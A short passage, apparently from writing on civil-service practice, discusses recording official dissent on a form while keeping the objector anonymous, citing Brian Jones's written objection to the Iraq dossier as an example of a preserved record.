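A junior official may not want the entry on dissent to show that they disagreed with a permanent secretary. The example therefore refers only to "one official", though in a team of six everyone will know who it was. Some people will stay silent, but others may find it easier to object when the form has a space for it. A written objection is also difficult to lose. Brian Jones's did not change the Iraq dossier, but it let later inquiries establish what he had said.
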